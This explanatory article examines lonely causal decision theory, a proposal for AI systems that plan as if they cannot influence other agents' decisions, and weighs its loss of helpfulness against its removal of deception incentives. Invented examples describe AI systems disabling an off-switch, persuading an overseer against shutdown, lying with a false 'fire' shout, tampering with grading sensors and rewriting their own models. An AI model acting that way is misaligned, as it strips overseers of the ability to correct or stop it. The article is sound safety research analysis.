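# Human overseers as agents in lonely causal decision theory: blocking manipulation at the cost of help and correction

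## How lonely causal decision theory works, and what marking a person as an agent does

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a proposed decision rule for AI systems. A system that follows it plans as if its actions could not affect what any other agent decides. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a person or another AI system. AI safety researchers Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger introduced LCDT in an August 2021 forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*.

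Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is meant to remove any reason an AI system might have to deceive people. A lie benefits the system only through what the listener then does, so a system that leaves that effect out of its plans has nothing to gain from lying. But polite requests and warnings also work only through what the listener does. If the system's overseers count as agents, the rule therefore removes the value of honest dealings with them as well. Much of the argument about LCDT concerns whether removing the incentive to deceive is worth that loss.

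### Causal graphs and causal decision theory

LCDT is a modified version of causal decision theory (CDT), a long-standing account of rational choice in philosophy. CDT starts from expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the chooser values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea through a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying raises his chance of passing. The correct calculation uses one probability of passing if he studies and another if he does not.

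A CDT reasoner picks the action with the best effects and ignores connections that are evidential but not causal. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't affect the next toss.

Researchers draw those effects as a causal graph, a diagram of variables (nodes) joined by arrows from cause to effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts shape the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine whether the user clicks. A node is upstream of every node it can affect, and those nodes are downstream of it.

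CDT values an action by setting the decision node to that action, leaving everything upstream unchanged and following the effects along the arrows. Setting the node to action a is written do(a). *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses an action's value under CDT as the expected utility given do(a) and the decision-maker's observations.

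Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a system making a single decision, a graph allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. In this graph, the user's opinions are on such a path. A recommender might therefore favour posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

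### Why the rule forbids more than deception

Shimi and Hubinger doubted that anyone could forbid deception directly. A definition precise enough to cover every case of deception would need a detailed account of what people want, which is already most of the problem of aligning an AI system with human goals. Even a good definition might be impossible to enforce against a system more capable than its overseers. In their example, an AI painter can probably find a picture to plagiarise more easily than its overseers can detect the plagiarism. So they looked for a broader property that would rule out deception along with some harmless behaviour.

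Ward and colleagues have since proposed one formal definition, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates. By their definition, one agent deceives another about a claim when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the claim is false, and the other agent believes the claim but the deceiver does not. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes work ranging from purely behavioural definitions to attempts to infer what a system believes.

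Still, LCDT rules out only one part of Ward and colleagues' definition, the part about causing the other's decision. A system that plans as though it cannot affect that decision cannot choose an action in order to bring it about, whatever anyone believes. This also rules out honest persuasion, which aims to cause a decision.

Shimi and Hubinger chose a form of myopia, or short-sightedness in planning, as their broad property. LessWrong's *Myopia* describes the most extreme form, in which a system considers only immediate rewards. Deception usually means giving something up now to gain more later, so a system that ignores the future looks safe.

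Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger had explained in *Open Problems in Myopia*, in March 2021, why that is not enough. A system that cares only about the current episode should press a button that gives it 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. But if the 10-point loss instead falls on every episode after the thousandth, and the system does not know which episode it is in, it stops pressing once it puts more than a 10 per cent chance on being past the thousandth. It then behaves as though it had long-term plans, even though it still cares only about the current episode. A system unsure whether it is still in training or already in use could hold back in the same way.

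Xu and Hubinger traced most of these problems to systems being too clever about decisions, and suggested looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. CDT met several of their requirements but failed another, because a CDT system would rewrite itself to follow a different decision theory when that led to better results.

LCDT is short-sighted only about agents, so a system following it can plan years ahead along any route that no agent's decision interrupts. A commenter on the post objected that "myopia" was a misleading name for this, and someone suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" in reply.

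### The rule step by step

1. Mark the agent nodes, meaning the nodes that stand for some agent's decision. In Shimi and Hubinger's worked problems the labels come with the problem. Elsewhere someone has to supply a test, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) borrows one from Kenton and colleagues: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.
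2. Make the cut. On every path of arrows from the system's present decision to an agent node, delete the last arrow. The system's own later decisions count as agent nodes. Arrows from things the system cannot affect, such as the weather, stay in place.
3. Replace each cut node with a fixed response. The system starts from a fixed prior, the probabilities it assigns in advance to its own possible actions. It works out how the person would react to each action and averages the reactions using those probabilities. The resulting distribution over the person's decisions stays the same whatever the system does.
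4. Choose as CDT would, using the altered graph.

In the recommender example, marking the user's click as an agent's decision deletes the arrows from posts to click and from opinions to click. The arrow from posts to opinions remains, but no path now leads from posts to the system's score. The system therefore loses its incentive to influence the user's opinions, along with any reason to show the user posts worth clicking on.

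Shimi and Hubinger state the rule in words. For one person downstream of the system, a formula restates it. Write a for the action under consideration, a′ for each action the system might take, h for what the person might do and U for utility. The fixed response is

P∗(h) = Σₐ′ prior(a′) × P(h | do(a′))

and the value of action a is

V(a) = Σₕ P∗(h) × E[U | do(a), h]

CDT differs only in using P(h | do(a)) where the second line has P∗(h). Because a appears in the last term, the system still counts effects that bypass the person's decision, such as the resources the action uses. Shimi and Hubinger left open how to compute the prior, but noted that it does not affect the choice in their test problems.

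### Asking someone to open a door

Shimi and Hubinger concede that a system that follows this rule "cannot even ask a human to open a door". They give no figures, so the following example uses invented ones to show why. Suppose an open door is worth 1 to the system and asking costs 0.1. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if the system asks and 0.05 if it doesn't. For a CDT system, the expected value of asking is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and that of staying silent is 0.05, so it asks.

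An LCDT system needs a prior over its own actions. If the prior gives asking and silence equal odds, the fixed response is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, so the system calculates with a 47.5 per cent chance of an open door whichever action it is considering. Silence is worth 0.475 and asking is worth 0.475 − 0.1 = 0.375, so the system stays silent, and the door actually stays shut 95 per cent of the time. A different prior would change both values by the same amount here, but in other problems it can change the choice.

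This is the exam student's reasoning, built in on purpose. Asking is wasted effort whether the door is going to open or stay shut.

The system could also have a third option, a false shout of "fire", which also reduces utility by 0.1 and gets the door open 99 times in 100. Under CDT, the shout is worth 0.89, more than the honest request, so a CDT system whose only goal is to get the door open will lie. If the LCDT system assigns equal odds to the three actions, its fixed response rises to about 0.647. Silence is then worth 0.647, and the lie and the honest request rank equally at 0.547.

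### Learning stays separate from choosing

LCDT applies the cut only when the system chooses an action. The system gives its effects on people no weight in that choice, but its learning goes on independently. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger explained that the system should know perfectly well that its actions affect people. If it instead believed that people never respond to requests, it would soon see evidence to the contrary.

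Koen Holtman, a researcher who commented on the post, described the system as having two models. The first is a reasonably accurate model of the world, including how people react to the system. The system builds the second by making the cuts, finds the best action in it, and then performs that action in the real world. Shimi added that the second model lacks the information that would show the cuts are unreal, so the system cannot use that information when choosing an action.

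In the door example, the figures 0.9 and 0.05 come from the accurate model. The system can learn both by watching people, and it needs both to calculate 0.475. If the person never opens the door unasked, the 0.05 will correctly fall to zero. But however accurate the figures become, the system never treats the difference between them as a reason to ask.

The cut also helps keep the system following LCDT, because it applies to the system's own later decisions. Rewriting itself to abandon LCDT would benefit the system only through what its later self decided, and LCDT calculates as if the system had no influence over those decisions. Plain CDT failed the requirement that a system keep its own decision rule. However, the cut protects only against changes the system itself chooses. A training process that builds the system's model of people from outside does not follow LCDT and could still change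 the system.

### Marked and unmarked people

Shimi and Hubinger's main hope for a useful LCDT system was a simulator, a system whose only aim is to output what some other system or person would output. When it simulates a liar, it may output lies, but it has no aim of its own that those lies would serve.

They most wanted to simulate HCH, an idealised adviser. Paul Christiano (2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* as a human who can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. He considered it the best available way to specify a human's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

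When a system deals with people directly, its behaviour depends heavily on which nodes are marked as agents. LCDT treats an unmarked person just as ordinary CDT would, so the system at the door shouts "fire". A person can go unmarked without an obvious labelling mistake. Shimi and Hubinger point out that if the system's model represents a human as a mechanism of parts, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT's guarantees no longer hold and deception becomes an option again.

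Marking a person as an agent removes the system's incentive to lie to them, along with its incentive to do anything else that helps only by influencing their choices. Suppose a system values only a patient's recovery, and the patient is taking a harmful drug. The system calculates that it gains nothing by warning the patient, because stopping the drug is the patient's decision, and the system treats the probability of that decision as fixed.

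## What the system can and cannot do for the people around it

An LCDT system has no reason to warn the patient about the harmful drug. But if it also controls a pump that delivers a second medicine straight into the patient's arm, it can still help by correcting a wrong dose of that medicine, because the dose affects their recovery without any decision by the patient.

For most tasks, whether an LCDT system can do them depends on whether the value of its action reaches the objective through a later human decision. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, calls a route from a system's decision to its utility a path to value. LCDT breaks every such path that runs through a person's decision and leaves the others intact.

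None of this is in dispute for simple tasks, as Shimi and Hubinger's own remark about the door shows.

### Instructions already given and instructions still to come

Once a person has given an instruction, nothing the system does next can affect their decision to give it, so there is no causal link to cut. The system can read the instruction, use everything it knows about the person to interpret it, and carry it out. It can likewise act on a correction it has already received. If the overseer has just told a cleaning robot to leave the kitchen and clean the hall, the robot can do so.

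It will do so only if its objective rewards following instructions. LCDT doesn't supply that objective.

The cut also doesn't affect every future decision. In a comment on the LCDT post, Holtman described a football-playing system about to shoot from close range, where the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing the ball move. Shimi replied that no arrow leads from the shot to the goalkeeper's choice, so LCDT and CDT give the same result. The system predicts where the goalkeeper will go and shoots accordingly. It can plan around rush-hour traffic in the same way, as long as its actions don't affect when people drive.

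The problem arises with instructions that the system's present action could affect. Suppose an overseer will choose between two shed designs this afternoon, the first with probability 0.6, and what the system does this morning could slightly sway the choice. The system earns 1 if it builds the chosen design. A CDT system waits, hears the choice and builds the chosen one.

For an LCDT system, both the overseer's choice and the system's own afternoon decision are downstream of what it does now. The arrow from the overseer's choice to the afternoon decision is the last on a path that starts with the system's action this morning, so LCDT cuts it. The system therefore calculates as if it will pick a design this afternoon at fixed odds, regardless of what the overseer tells it. If those odds are also 0.6 and 0.4, waiting gives a match with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Starting on the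 likelier design immediately gives 0.6, so the system starts building before the overseer has spoken.

That follows from the rule as Shimi and Hubinger state it. Holtman noted that they leave open whether the fixed prior may take earlier events into account, and a prior that did so could make waiting worthwhile again. But if the system does wait, for any reason, it can follow the afternoon's instruction.

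### Who or what does the scoring

Approval shows how much difference a single agent node can make. Shimi and Hubinger set the same task in two versions. In both, the system chooses between two actions, one of which its overseers want. In the first version, a person looks at the system's output and scores it 1 or 0. In the second, the score comes from comparing the output directly with the wanted action, and no person is involved.

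LCDT fails the first version. If the prior gives the two actions equal odds, the system expects an approval of 0.5 whichever output it picks. If the prior puts 0.9 on the wanted action, it expects 0.9 for either output. The outputs tie even if the system knows exactly which one the person would approve. Penalties then decide the choice, so a wrong answer that takes less computing beats a right one that takes more.

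The second version has no agent node between the output and the score. The system picks the wanted action, just as CDT would.

Holtman made the same distinction for systems that collect rewards over many steps. When a person in the system's environment gives the reward, he wrote, "any random policy will perform equally well" in the model the system plans with, so the system stops responding to its reward and becomes useless for economic purposes. When the reward comes from a sensor, or from software that reads one, the system may perform very well, provided nobody has marked the sensor or the software as an agent.

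A packing robot that uses LCDT has no reason to pack well if a foreman grades each box. If a scale and a camera grade the boxes instead, it has a reason to pack well but none to trick the warehouse staff into packing boxes for it. Holtman saw this as the useful case for LCDT, because the rule suppresses the incentive to control or deceive bystanders while the job still gets done. However, LCDT protects only decisions, so the robot could still tamper with the scale.

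Both comparisons concern the objective a system uses to plan. Developers could still use human approval as a training signal, since training happens outside the system's own choices.

### Answers, explanations and questions

A system that only gives advice has a harder time than the packing robot, because it can affect the world only through whoever reads the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this with a single number, ε. In each round, the person does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser has no influence when ε = 0 and is in effect acting directly when ε = 1.

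However high ε is, an LCDT adviser chooses what to write as if the person would behave the same way after any message. If its objective depends on what the person then does, it scores good advice, bad advice and an empty message equally.

In Oberman's model, following advice today makes a person more likely to follow it tomorrow, so an adviser rewarded for approval can benefit from deepening that reliance. Whether it does depends heavily on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the best strategy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Under LCDT, with the person marked as an agent, both the approval and the extra influence benefit the adviser only through the person's decisions. This removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, however long the relationship lasts, but it also removes the incentive to advise well.

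Accuracy survives better. If a program scores each answer against the truth, no human decision lies between the answer and the score, and the system can choose its answers well. The questions can even be about people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that can model people and forecast the effects of its own answers, although its training never favours one answer over another for the sake of those effects. (Forecasts that change the event they predict raise a further problem.)

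Accuracy is only part of what makes an answer useful. A doctor who asks whether two drugs interact could get one clear sentence, or thirty correct pages with that sentence on page 22. If both answers score the same for accuracy, LCDT gives the system no reason to prefer the short one. The system favors clarity and relevance only if its objective rewards them directly, for instance through a program that scores readability, and it then optimizes for the program's score rather than the doctor's understanding.

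Explanations have the same weakness, and here researchers have defined exactly what goes missing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. The decision scores 1 if the physician operates and finds disease, 0 if the physician operates and finds none, and an amount in between if there is no biopsy. What they call the behavioural value of an explanation is the causal effect of giving it to the people who decide. In the biopsy case, with the physician's score as the objective, that comes to

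E[score | do(explain)] − E[score | do(say nothing)]

LCDT sets this difference to zero, because it holds the physician's decision fixed in both terms.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideally rational decision-maker who already has the patient's data and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The explanation is useful only if it helps an actual physician make better use of that information.

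It is less clear how much people lose in practice when a system has no reason to explain itself. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated that making the best use of the patient's data could raise a decision-maker's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without that data. No explanation could help a physician gain more than that. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions, so users might not have lost much without the kinds of explanation used in those studies. But these results are weak evidence of what people would lose if a far more capable adviser never explained anything.

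The evidence on clarifying questions is stronger. An assistant asked about "football", for example, may need to know which sport the user means. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that language models rarely ask because of how people rate their responses during training. Raters who see only the conversation so far may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. The researchers therefore used simulated users to reply to each question, and ranked the questions by whether the final answer was the one each user wanted. Models trained on those rankings scored 4 to 5 per cent higher than models trained on ordinary ratings on F1, a measure of how well the answers matched the ones users wanted.

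In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by simulating several more turns of conversation after each response and rewarding the response for how things turned out. The training raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems discussed over several turns from 11 per cent to 16.5 per cent, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it only to 12.5 per cent. In a writing task with 201 participants, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. In a separate test on document editing, rewards based on the simulated turns worked better than rewards based on the immediate response alone.

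Neither team tested LCDT, and both were training models rather than changing how a system plans. But the rewards that made the difference depended on how a response affected the user's reply and, through it, the rest of the conversation. An LCDT planner assumes that its response affects neither the user's reply nor its own next answer, so it treats a clarifying question as a delay with no benefit.

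### Fetching and teaching

LCDT restricts physical help the least. A household robot whose objective is to have a dropped book back on the desk can pick it up and put it there. It can also work out the route, open the doors itself and come back with the right book.

The robot has no reason to teach the book's owner to use a grabbing tool. The lesson gets the book onto the desk only if the owner decides to use the tool, so the robot counts the effort of teaching but none of the benefit. As long as fetching the book is worth the effort, the robot fetches it, even if teaching would take less effort and the owner would much rather manage alone.

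A system that directly valued its pupil's knowledge could still have some reason to explain things. Knowledge is not a decision, so the arrow from a lesson to what the pupil knows can survive the cut, as with the recommender and its user's opinions. But the system would have no reason to persuade the pupil to practise.

LCDT makes a system passive, and it also leads the system to favour doing something itself over enabling a person to do it when both would achieve the same result. This preference is mildly annoying when it concerns a dropped book, but it can be dangerous when it concerns an off-switch.

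### Correction and the off-switch

Accepting correction involves more than obeying it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from four criteria for a correctable system that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

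LCDT fits the second criterion well but the third poorly. The system gains nothing by reporting a broken stop button, because a report helps only if somebody then decides to fix the button.

Carey and Everitt distinguish obedience from vigilance. An obedient system shuts down whenever the overseer asks. An overseer is vigilant if they ask whenever carrying on would be worse, in expectation, than stopping. Carey and Everitt proved that a system does the human no overall harm in expectation if it obeys, keeps the overseer vigilant and can always be shut down without leaving the human worse off than a neutral baseline. An LCDT system could be perfectly obedient and still do nothing to keep the overseer vigilant. If it finds a fault in its own work that the overseer would want to know about, telling them is useful only because they might then request a shutdown.

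Older proposals have a similar gap. Carey and Everitt describe a method called causal indifference, which removes a system's incentive to influence the instructions it receives, though the system still prepares for whichever instruction arrives. This method, too, gives the system no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

An invented off-switch case shows a worse problem. Running is worth 10 to the system, a shutdown is worth 0, and the overseer will press the switch with probability 0.3 unless the system interferes. The system can comply by leaving the overseer and the switch alone. It can persuade the overseer not to press, which subtracts 0.2 from its payoff and lowers the probability to 0.05. Or it can disable the switch, which subtracts 1 and guarantees that it keeps running. In this example, LCDT uses a fixed prior that puts all its weight on complying, so the probability of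 a press stays at 0.3 in its calculation.

| Action | Value under CDT | Value under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Persuade the overseer | 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 = 9.3 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 = 6.8 |
| Disable the switch | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The CDT system persuades. The LCDT system sees no benefit in persuasion, so it disables the switch.

Here the cut protects the overseer's decision, as intended, but the switch is hardware, so the arrow from the system's action to the switch stays in place. Hubinger made the general point in the comments under the LCDT post that the system will still try to change things downstream of a person if it can reach them by a route that does not go through the person.

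Whatever prior probability the LCDT system assigns to a press, persuading scores 0.2 less than complying, so the system never persuades. It disables the switch whenever that fixed probability is above 0.1. If the penalty for disabling the switch were above 3, the LCDT system in this example would leave it alone, while the CDT system would still persuade. Overseers can therefore protect themselves to some extent under LCDT by making the switch hard to reach or break.

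The underlying problem is that the overseer's decision still affects the system's utility. Holtman's definition of indifference is stricter than what LCDT provides. Under his definition, a system is indifferent to a variable only if its expected utility would stay the same whatever determined that variable. An LCDT system doesn't count on having any influence over the press, but a press still lowers its utility by 10.

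Holtman's own stop-button design removes the system's stake in whether the button is pressed. It leaves the button's effect out of the model the system plans with, so the system plans as if it will keep running even after a press. With the numbers above, complying would be worth 10, persuading 9.8 and disabling 9, so the system would comply. The design has a different weakness, which is that people in its planning model still respond to what the system does. Holtman describes a paperclip-making system that might threaten people into helping, and might first block the stop button to make the threat more effective. LCDT gives such threats no value because they work through people's decisions.

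A system with no stake in its correction signal may still damage the hardware that carries it. Holtman designed a system that takes corrections through an input terminal and is indifferent to the signal the terminal sends. He pointed out that it might still take the terminal apart for spare parts or scrap metal. His remedy was to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a cheaper supply of parts and scrap nearby. An LCDT system could also dismantle a terminal for its materials, since a terminal isn't an agent.

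One consolation for overseers is that an LCDT system has no reason to hide what it is doing. Suppose the overseer pulls the plug nine times out of ten after seeing the cut wires, but never otherwise. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The LCDT system still values it at 9, because it treats pulling the plug as another human decision that its actions can't influence. Its prior assumes that the system complies, so it expects the overseer not to pull the plug. If covering up the damage reduced the payoff by a further 0.2, the system would value hidden sabotage at 8.8 and leave the wires in plain view.

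In the discussion under the LCDT post, Shimi at first suggested that such a system would reveal its interference to anyone watching. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought it more accurate to say that the system would make no effort to hide it, since it has no incentive to hide or reveal it. Collman's version fits the system's calculation better. Overseers see the sabotage only if they happen to be looking, and seeing it helps them only if they have some other way to stop the system.

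The table below applies the test to the tasks in this section, assuming that the system's objective rewards the result in question and that everyone involved counts as an agent.

| Task | How the value reaches the objective | Result under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction or correction already received | The human decision is upstream | Works |
| Wait for an instruction its actions could affect, then follow it | Through the overseer's choice and the system's own later decision | Harmful if it commits to a guess first |
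| Produce work that a person grades | Through the person's judgement | Indifferent |
| Produce work that a sensor or program grades | Directly | Works, but the sensor is open to tampering |
| Give an accurate answer that a program checks | Directly | Works |
| Make an answer clear, or explain it, so that someone decides better | Through the reader's decision | Indifferent |
| Ask a clarifying question | Through the user's reply and the system's next answer | Indifferent |
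| Fetch an object | Directly | Works |
| Teach someone to fetch it | Through the learner's decisions | Indifferent |
| Report a fault or a broken stop button | Through the overseer's response | Indifferent |
| Talk an overseer out of a shutdown | Through the overseer's decision | Indifferent, so it does not try |
| Leave an off-switch or correction terminal intact | Tampering pays off through the hardware | Harmful if tampering is cheap enough |

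## The case for accepting the loss: systems that only imitate or predict

Shimi and Hubinger accepted these losses because they intended LCDT for a narrow use, building a simulator. A simulator never needs to persuade anyone, so it loses little by planning as though it can't.

A system that only imitates can still be helpful. If its objective is to match what a conscientious doctor would write, it will warn the patient taking the harmful drug, because the doctor would. The doctor would give the warning out of concern for its effect on the patient, but the system only has to match what the doctor would write. It would also ask a clarifying question or report a broken stop button if the person it imitates would do so.

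### Imitating one person

The simplest test problem in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* has a human and the system each choose between two actions. The human takes the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The system earns 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't. Using these odds, the system values the first action at 0.25 and the second at 0.75, so it picks the second.

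LCDT cuts no causal links here, because the system's choice has no effect on the human's. It therefore gives the same answer as CDT and never uses the fixed prior. In the approval problem, by contrast, the system's output affects the person who scores it.

The system picks the second action every time, as Shimi and Hubinger intended. If it copied the human's odds, it would match the human's choice only 1/16 + 9/16 = 62.5 per cent of the time. As a side effect, this kind of imitation turns tendencies into rules. If a doctor would warn three such patients in four, the system warns all of them, and if the doctor would warn one in four, it warns none.

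CDT does equally well on this problem, so the problem gives no reason to prefer LCDT. The two rules lead to different choices when one answer can affect later ones. In another of Shimi and Hubinger's problems, the system imitates a human over many rounds and knows what the human will do in every round but the last. If the system has been wrong in every earlier round, the last human copies its final action. Otherwise the last human chooses at random.

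In an invented example, a system earns 1 for matching the human's choice in each of the first nine rounds and 100 for a match in the tenth. Honest imitation earns 9 + 50 = 59 on average, because it has a 50% chance of matching the last choice. Getting the first nine wrong on purpose makes the last choice predictable and earns 100, so a CDT system does that. An LCDT system treats the last human's choice as beyond its influence, so it matches the human in all nine early rounds. A simulator that follows CDT could therefore give bad answers now to make its users more predictable later, and LCDT removes that incentive.

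### Imitating an idealised adviser

A single doctor can give only limited help, so Shimi and Hubinger turned to HCH, the adviser made of a human consulting copies of themselves. Asked whether the patient should stop the drug, the simulated human might have one copy check for interactions and another work out how to reduce the dose safely. Each copy could pass smaller questions to further copies. The system earns utility when its output matches HCH's final answer.

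Nobody can run an endless tree of consultations and record the results, so ordinary imitation learning would have no examples of the behaviour to learn from. In Shimi's view, simulation has the advantage that it could model a process no one has observed, including an ideal one.

The copies have to influence each other for HCH to work, and LCDT allows this because it cuts only paths that start from the system's own decision. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant, symmetric CDT, that also cuts the links between other agents. They rejected it because it would model HCH as a group of people whose questions have no effect on the answers they get.

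The simulated human can plan years ahead and think hard about how the patient will take the news. The simulator may have to follow all of that reasoning, but as Shimi explained in the comments, it does so only to predict the human's answer accurately. It doesn't choose the answer for its effect on the patient or to make the next question easier to predict.

The quality of the help then depends on HCH and on the system's model of it, and LCDT doesn't improve either one. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception. Holtman worried that small errors in the model of one human could grow as copies consult copies. As a rough illustration, if an answer depends on 100 independent sub-answers, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Collman thought this might be manageable if the model of humans is not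 overconfident, because uncertainty would then build up rather than hidden error.

Shimi and Hubinger also expected a system that explicitly models HCH to be easier to understand than a network trained to behave like HCH. Collman doubted this, because the system's causal graph could consist of some data, a single opaque "HCH function" and an output, which would be just as hard to understand as the network. Shimi replied that a competitive system would probably have to model the human in more detail, and that researchers would at least know which part of the graph stood for the human. Collman agreed that this seemed likely for the right kind of system, but didn't think LCDT would contribute much to it. A more modest benefit is that the simulator has no reason to hide its workings from researchers who inspect it, even when it simulates a liar.

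### A preference rather than a false belief

LCDT seems to build a false assumption into the system, since people do respond to requests. A very capable system might find the error and work around it, just as it would correct a false sum written into its arithmetic.

Defenders can answer that the cut describes the system's preferences and is not a claim about the world. The formula for the value of an action allows either reading. If P∗(h) is a belief, it is the system's forecast of what the person will do, and it is wrong. If P∗(h) is part of a preference, the system uses it only to rank its options, and its real forecast is P(h | do(a)), which is accurate. In the door example, the system correctly predicts that asking works but still ranks it below silence, and no observation can refute a ranking. Similarly, a scrupulous salesperson may know that flattery works and give that no weight when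 deciding what to say.

This fits Hubinger's remark that the system should know it affects people. It also explains why Shimi and Hubinger used such simple test problems. They needed to know whether a system with such odd preferences could still do anything useful. They weren't proposing a theory of rational choice, so it hardly matters whether LCDT handles the puzzles philosophers use to compare such theories.

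This preference, however, is stranger than "succeed, but not by using people". In the off-switch example, the system ignores its influence on the overseer's decision but still has a preference about the result. A scrupulous person who refused to talk the overseer out of a shutdown would not normally feel free to cut the wires. Treating the system's disregard for its influence as a preference rather than a mistaken belief answers the worry that it will discover its mistake, but the system behaves the same way under both readings.

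### Would the system abandon the rule?

Even a system with no false beliefs might replace its decision rule if another one served it better. Shimi and Hubinger tested this by adding an earlier step where the system can rewrite its own algorithm.

In the simple imitation problem, a CDT system has no reason to rewrite anything, because it will already make the best choice at the next step. Imitating HCH is different, because the system can also rewrite its internal model of HCH. With the same odds as before, it expects to match HCH 75 per cent of the time. If it alters the model so that HCH always gives the same answer, it expects to match every time. A CDT system therefore makes the change, and from then on its advice comes from the simplified model.

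An LCDT system already calculates no benefit from changing its later self, and here it also treats the humans inside the HCH model as unaffected by its decision. It therefore does whatever takes the least effort, which Shimi and Hubinger assume is to leave everything as it is.

This depends on cutting off influence completely. Shimi and Hubinger also looked at a version of LCDT that lets influence pass through one decision before cutting it off. That version rewrote itself in every problem where it could, except the simplest imitation problem.

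But a system that has no reason to change itself also has no reason to preserve itself. Collman suggested that an LCDT system might delete itself to free disk space, since it would assume that its later self gives the same output whatever it does now. Hubinger accepted this for LCDT systems in general, adding that developers would see the behaviour in training and correct it, but he argued that a system imitating HCH wouldn't delete itself, because HCH wouldn't.

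That argument is convincing if deletion is one of the outputs that the system compares with HCH's. It is weaker if the system also makes housekeeping decisions that HCH never faces, and Hubinger wanted it to make some of these. He thought LCDT was attractive mainly because it would let a system work out for itself how to simulate efficiently, including how to divide resources between methods.

Another commenter pointed out a way around the rule. A system might assume that it can never influence its future self, but still calculate that changing a few logic gates in a certain processor has useful results. LCDT prevents this only if the system's model represents the gates as part of an agent.

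### Agents inside the simulation

Using LCDT to simulate people creates a problem, as Collman argued at length, because a good simulation may contain agents. Suppose the system could improve its answer by giving one of the simulated copies more time to think. The improvement depends on what that copy then decides. If the copy counts as an agent, LCDT gives the improvement no weight, so the system can't distinguish a good adjustment from a useless one.

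Hubinger first replied that LCDT still lets the system affect things downstream of an agent by routes that bypass the agent. The system can't expect to change what HCH says, but it can change its own output to agree with HCH. Collman conceded this, then pointed out that many adjustments to a simulation would have some effects through simulated agents and some by other routes. The system would count only the effects by other routes, so it would usually be wrong about what an adjustment would do.

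Hubinger agreed that this was "a real concern", but only for systems that run agents internally, not for those that merely aim to match one. An LCDT system would look for a way to compute HCH's answer without creating any agents. For example, a table of a doctor's past answers contains no agent, while a working model that weighs symptoms and adapts to new cases might. Hubinger thought avoiding internal agents could well be safer but might be impossible to do efficiently.

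Collman doubted that it was possible even in principle. If a simulation responds to every input as a person would, then judged by behaviour it is as much an agent as the person is. If developers exempted the simulation because none of its parts is an agent, the same reasoning would exempt human beings and reopen the loophole that lets a system manipulate people by modelling them as machinery.

Hubinger said the underlying problem was dividing a system's own decision into smaller computations and knowing which of them to label as agents. He noted that every theory based on CDT faces some version of this problem, and hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for working out causal structure, would help. Collman suggested ranking LCDT systems so that each could influence those ranked above it, but thought this probably wouldn't work.

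Collman's objection weakens the case for simulators more than the door example does, because Shimi and Hubinger needed their system to simulate people well but didn't need it to ask for a door to open.

### Where the model of people comes from

The imitation problem gives the system the human's odds. A real system would have to get them itself, and each possible source creates a difficulty.

If an outside process supplies a finished model of HCH, LCDT adds almost nothing, because the system only runs the model and repeats its answer. Nearly all of the ability and the danger come from the process that built the model.

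LCDT causes a problem if the system has to build the model itself. Suppose an hour of study today would raise its chance of matching the human tomorrow from 0.75 to 0.95. The benefit depends on tomorrow's choice of output, which is one of the system's own later decisions. LCDT holds that decision fixed, so the system has no reason to study.

Hubinger's separation of learning from choosing addresses this problem, since a training process can keep improving the model without the system ever deciding to learn, much as small children learn to talk without planning to. A commenter on the LCDT post had a related worry that serious thinking takes many steps, such as gathering background and looking at a problem from different sides. Shimi agreed that this was a fair concern for an LCDT system that tackles problems directly. But a simulator can follow the many-step thinking of whoever it simulates.

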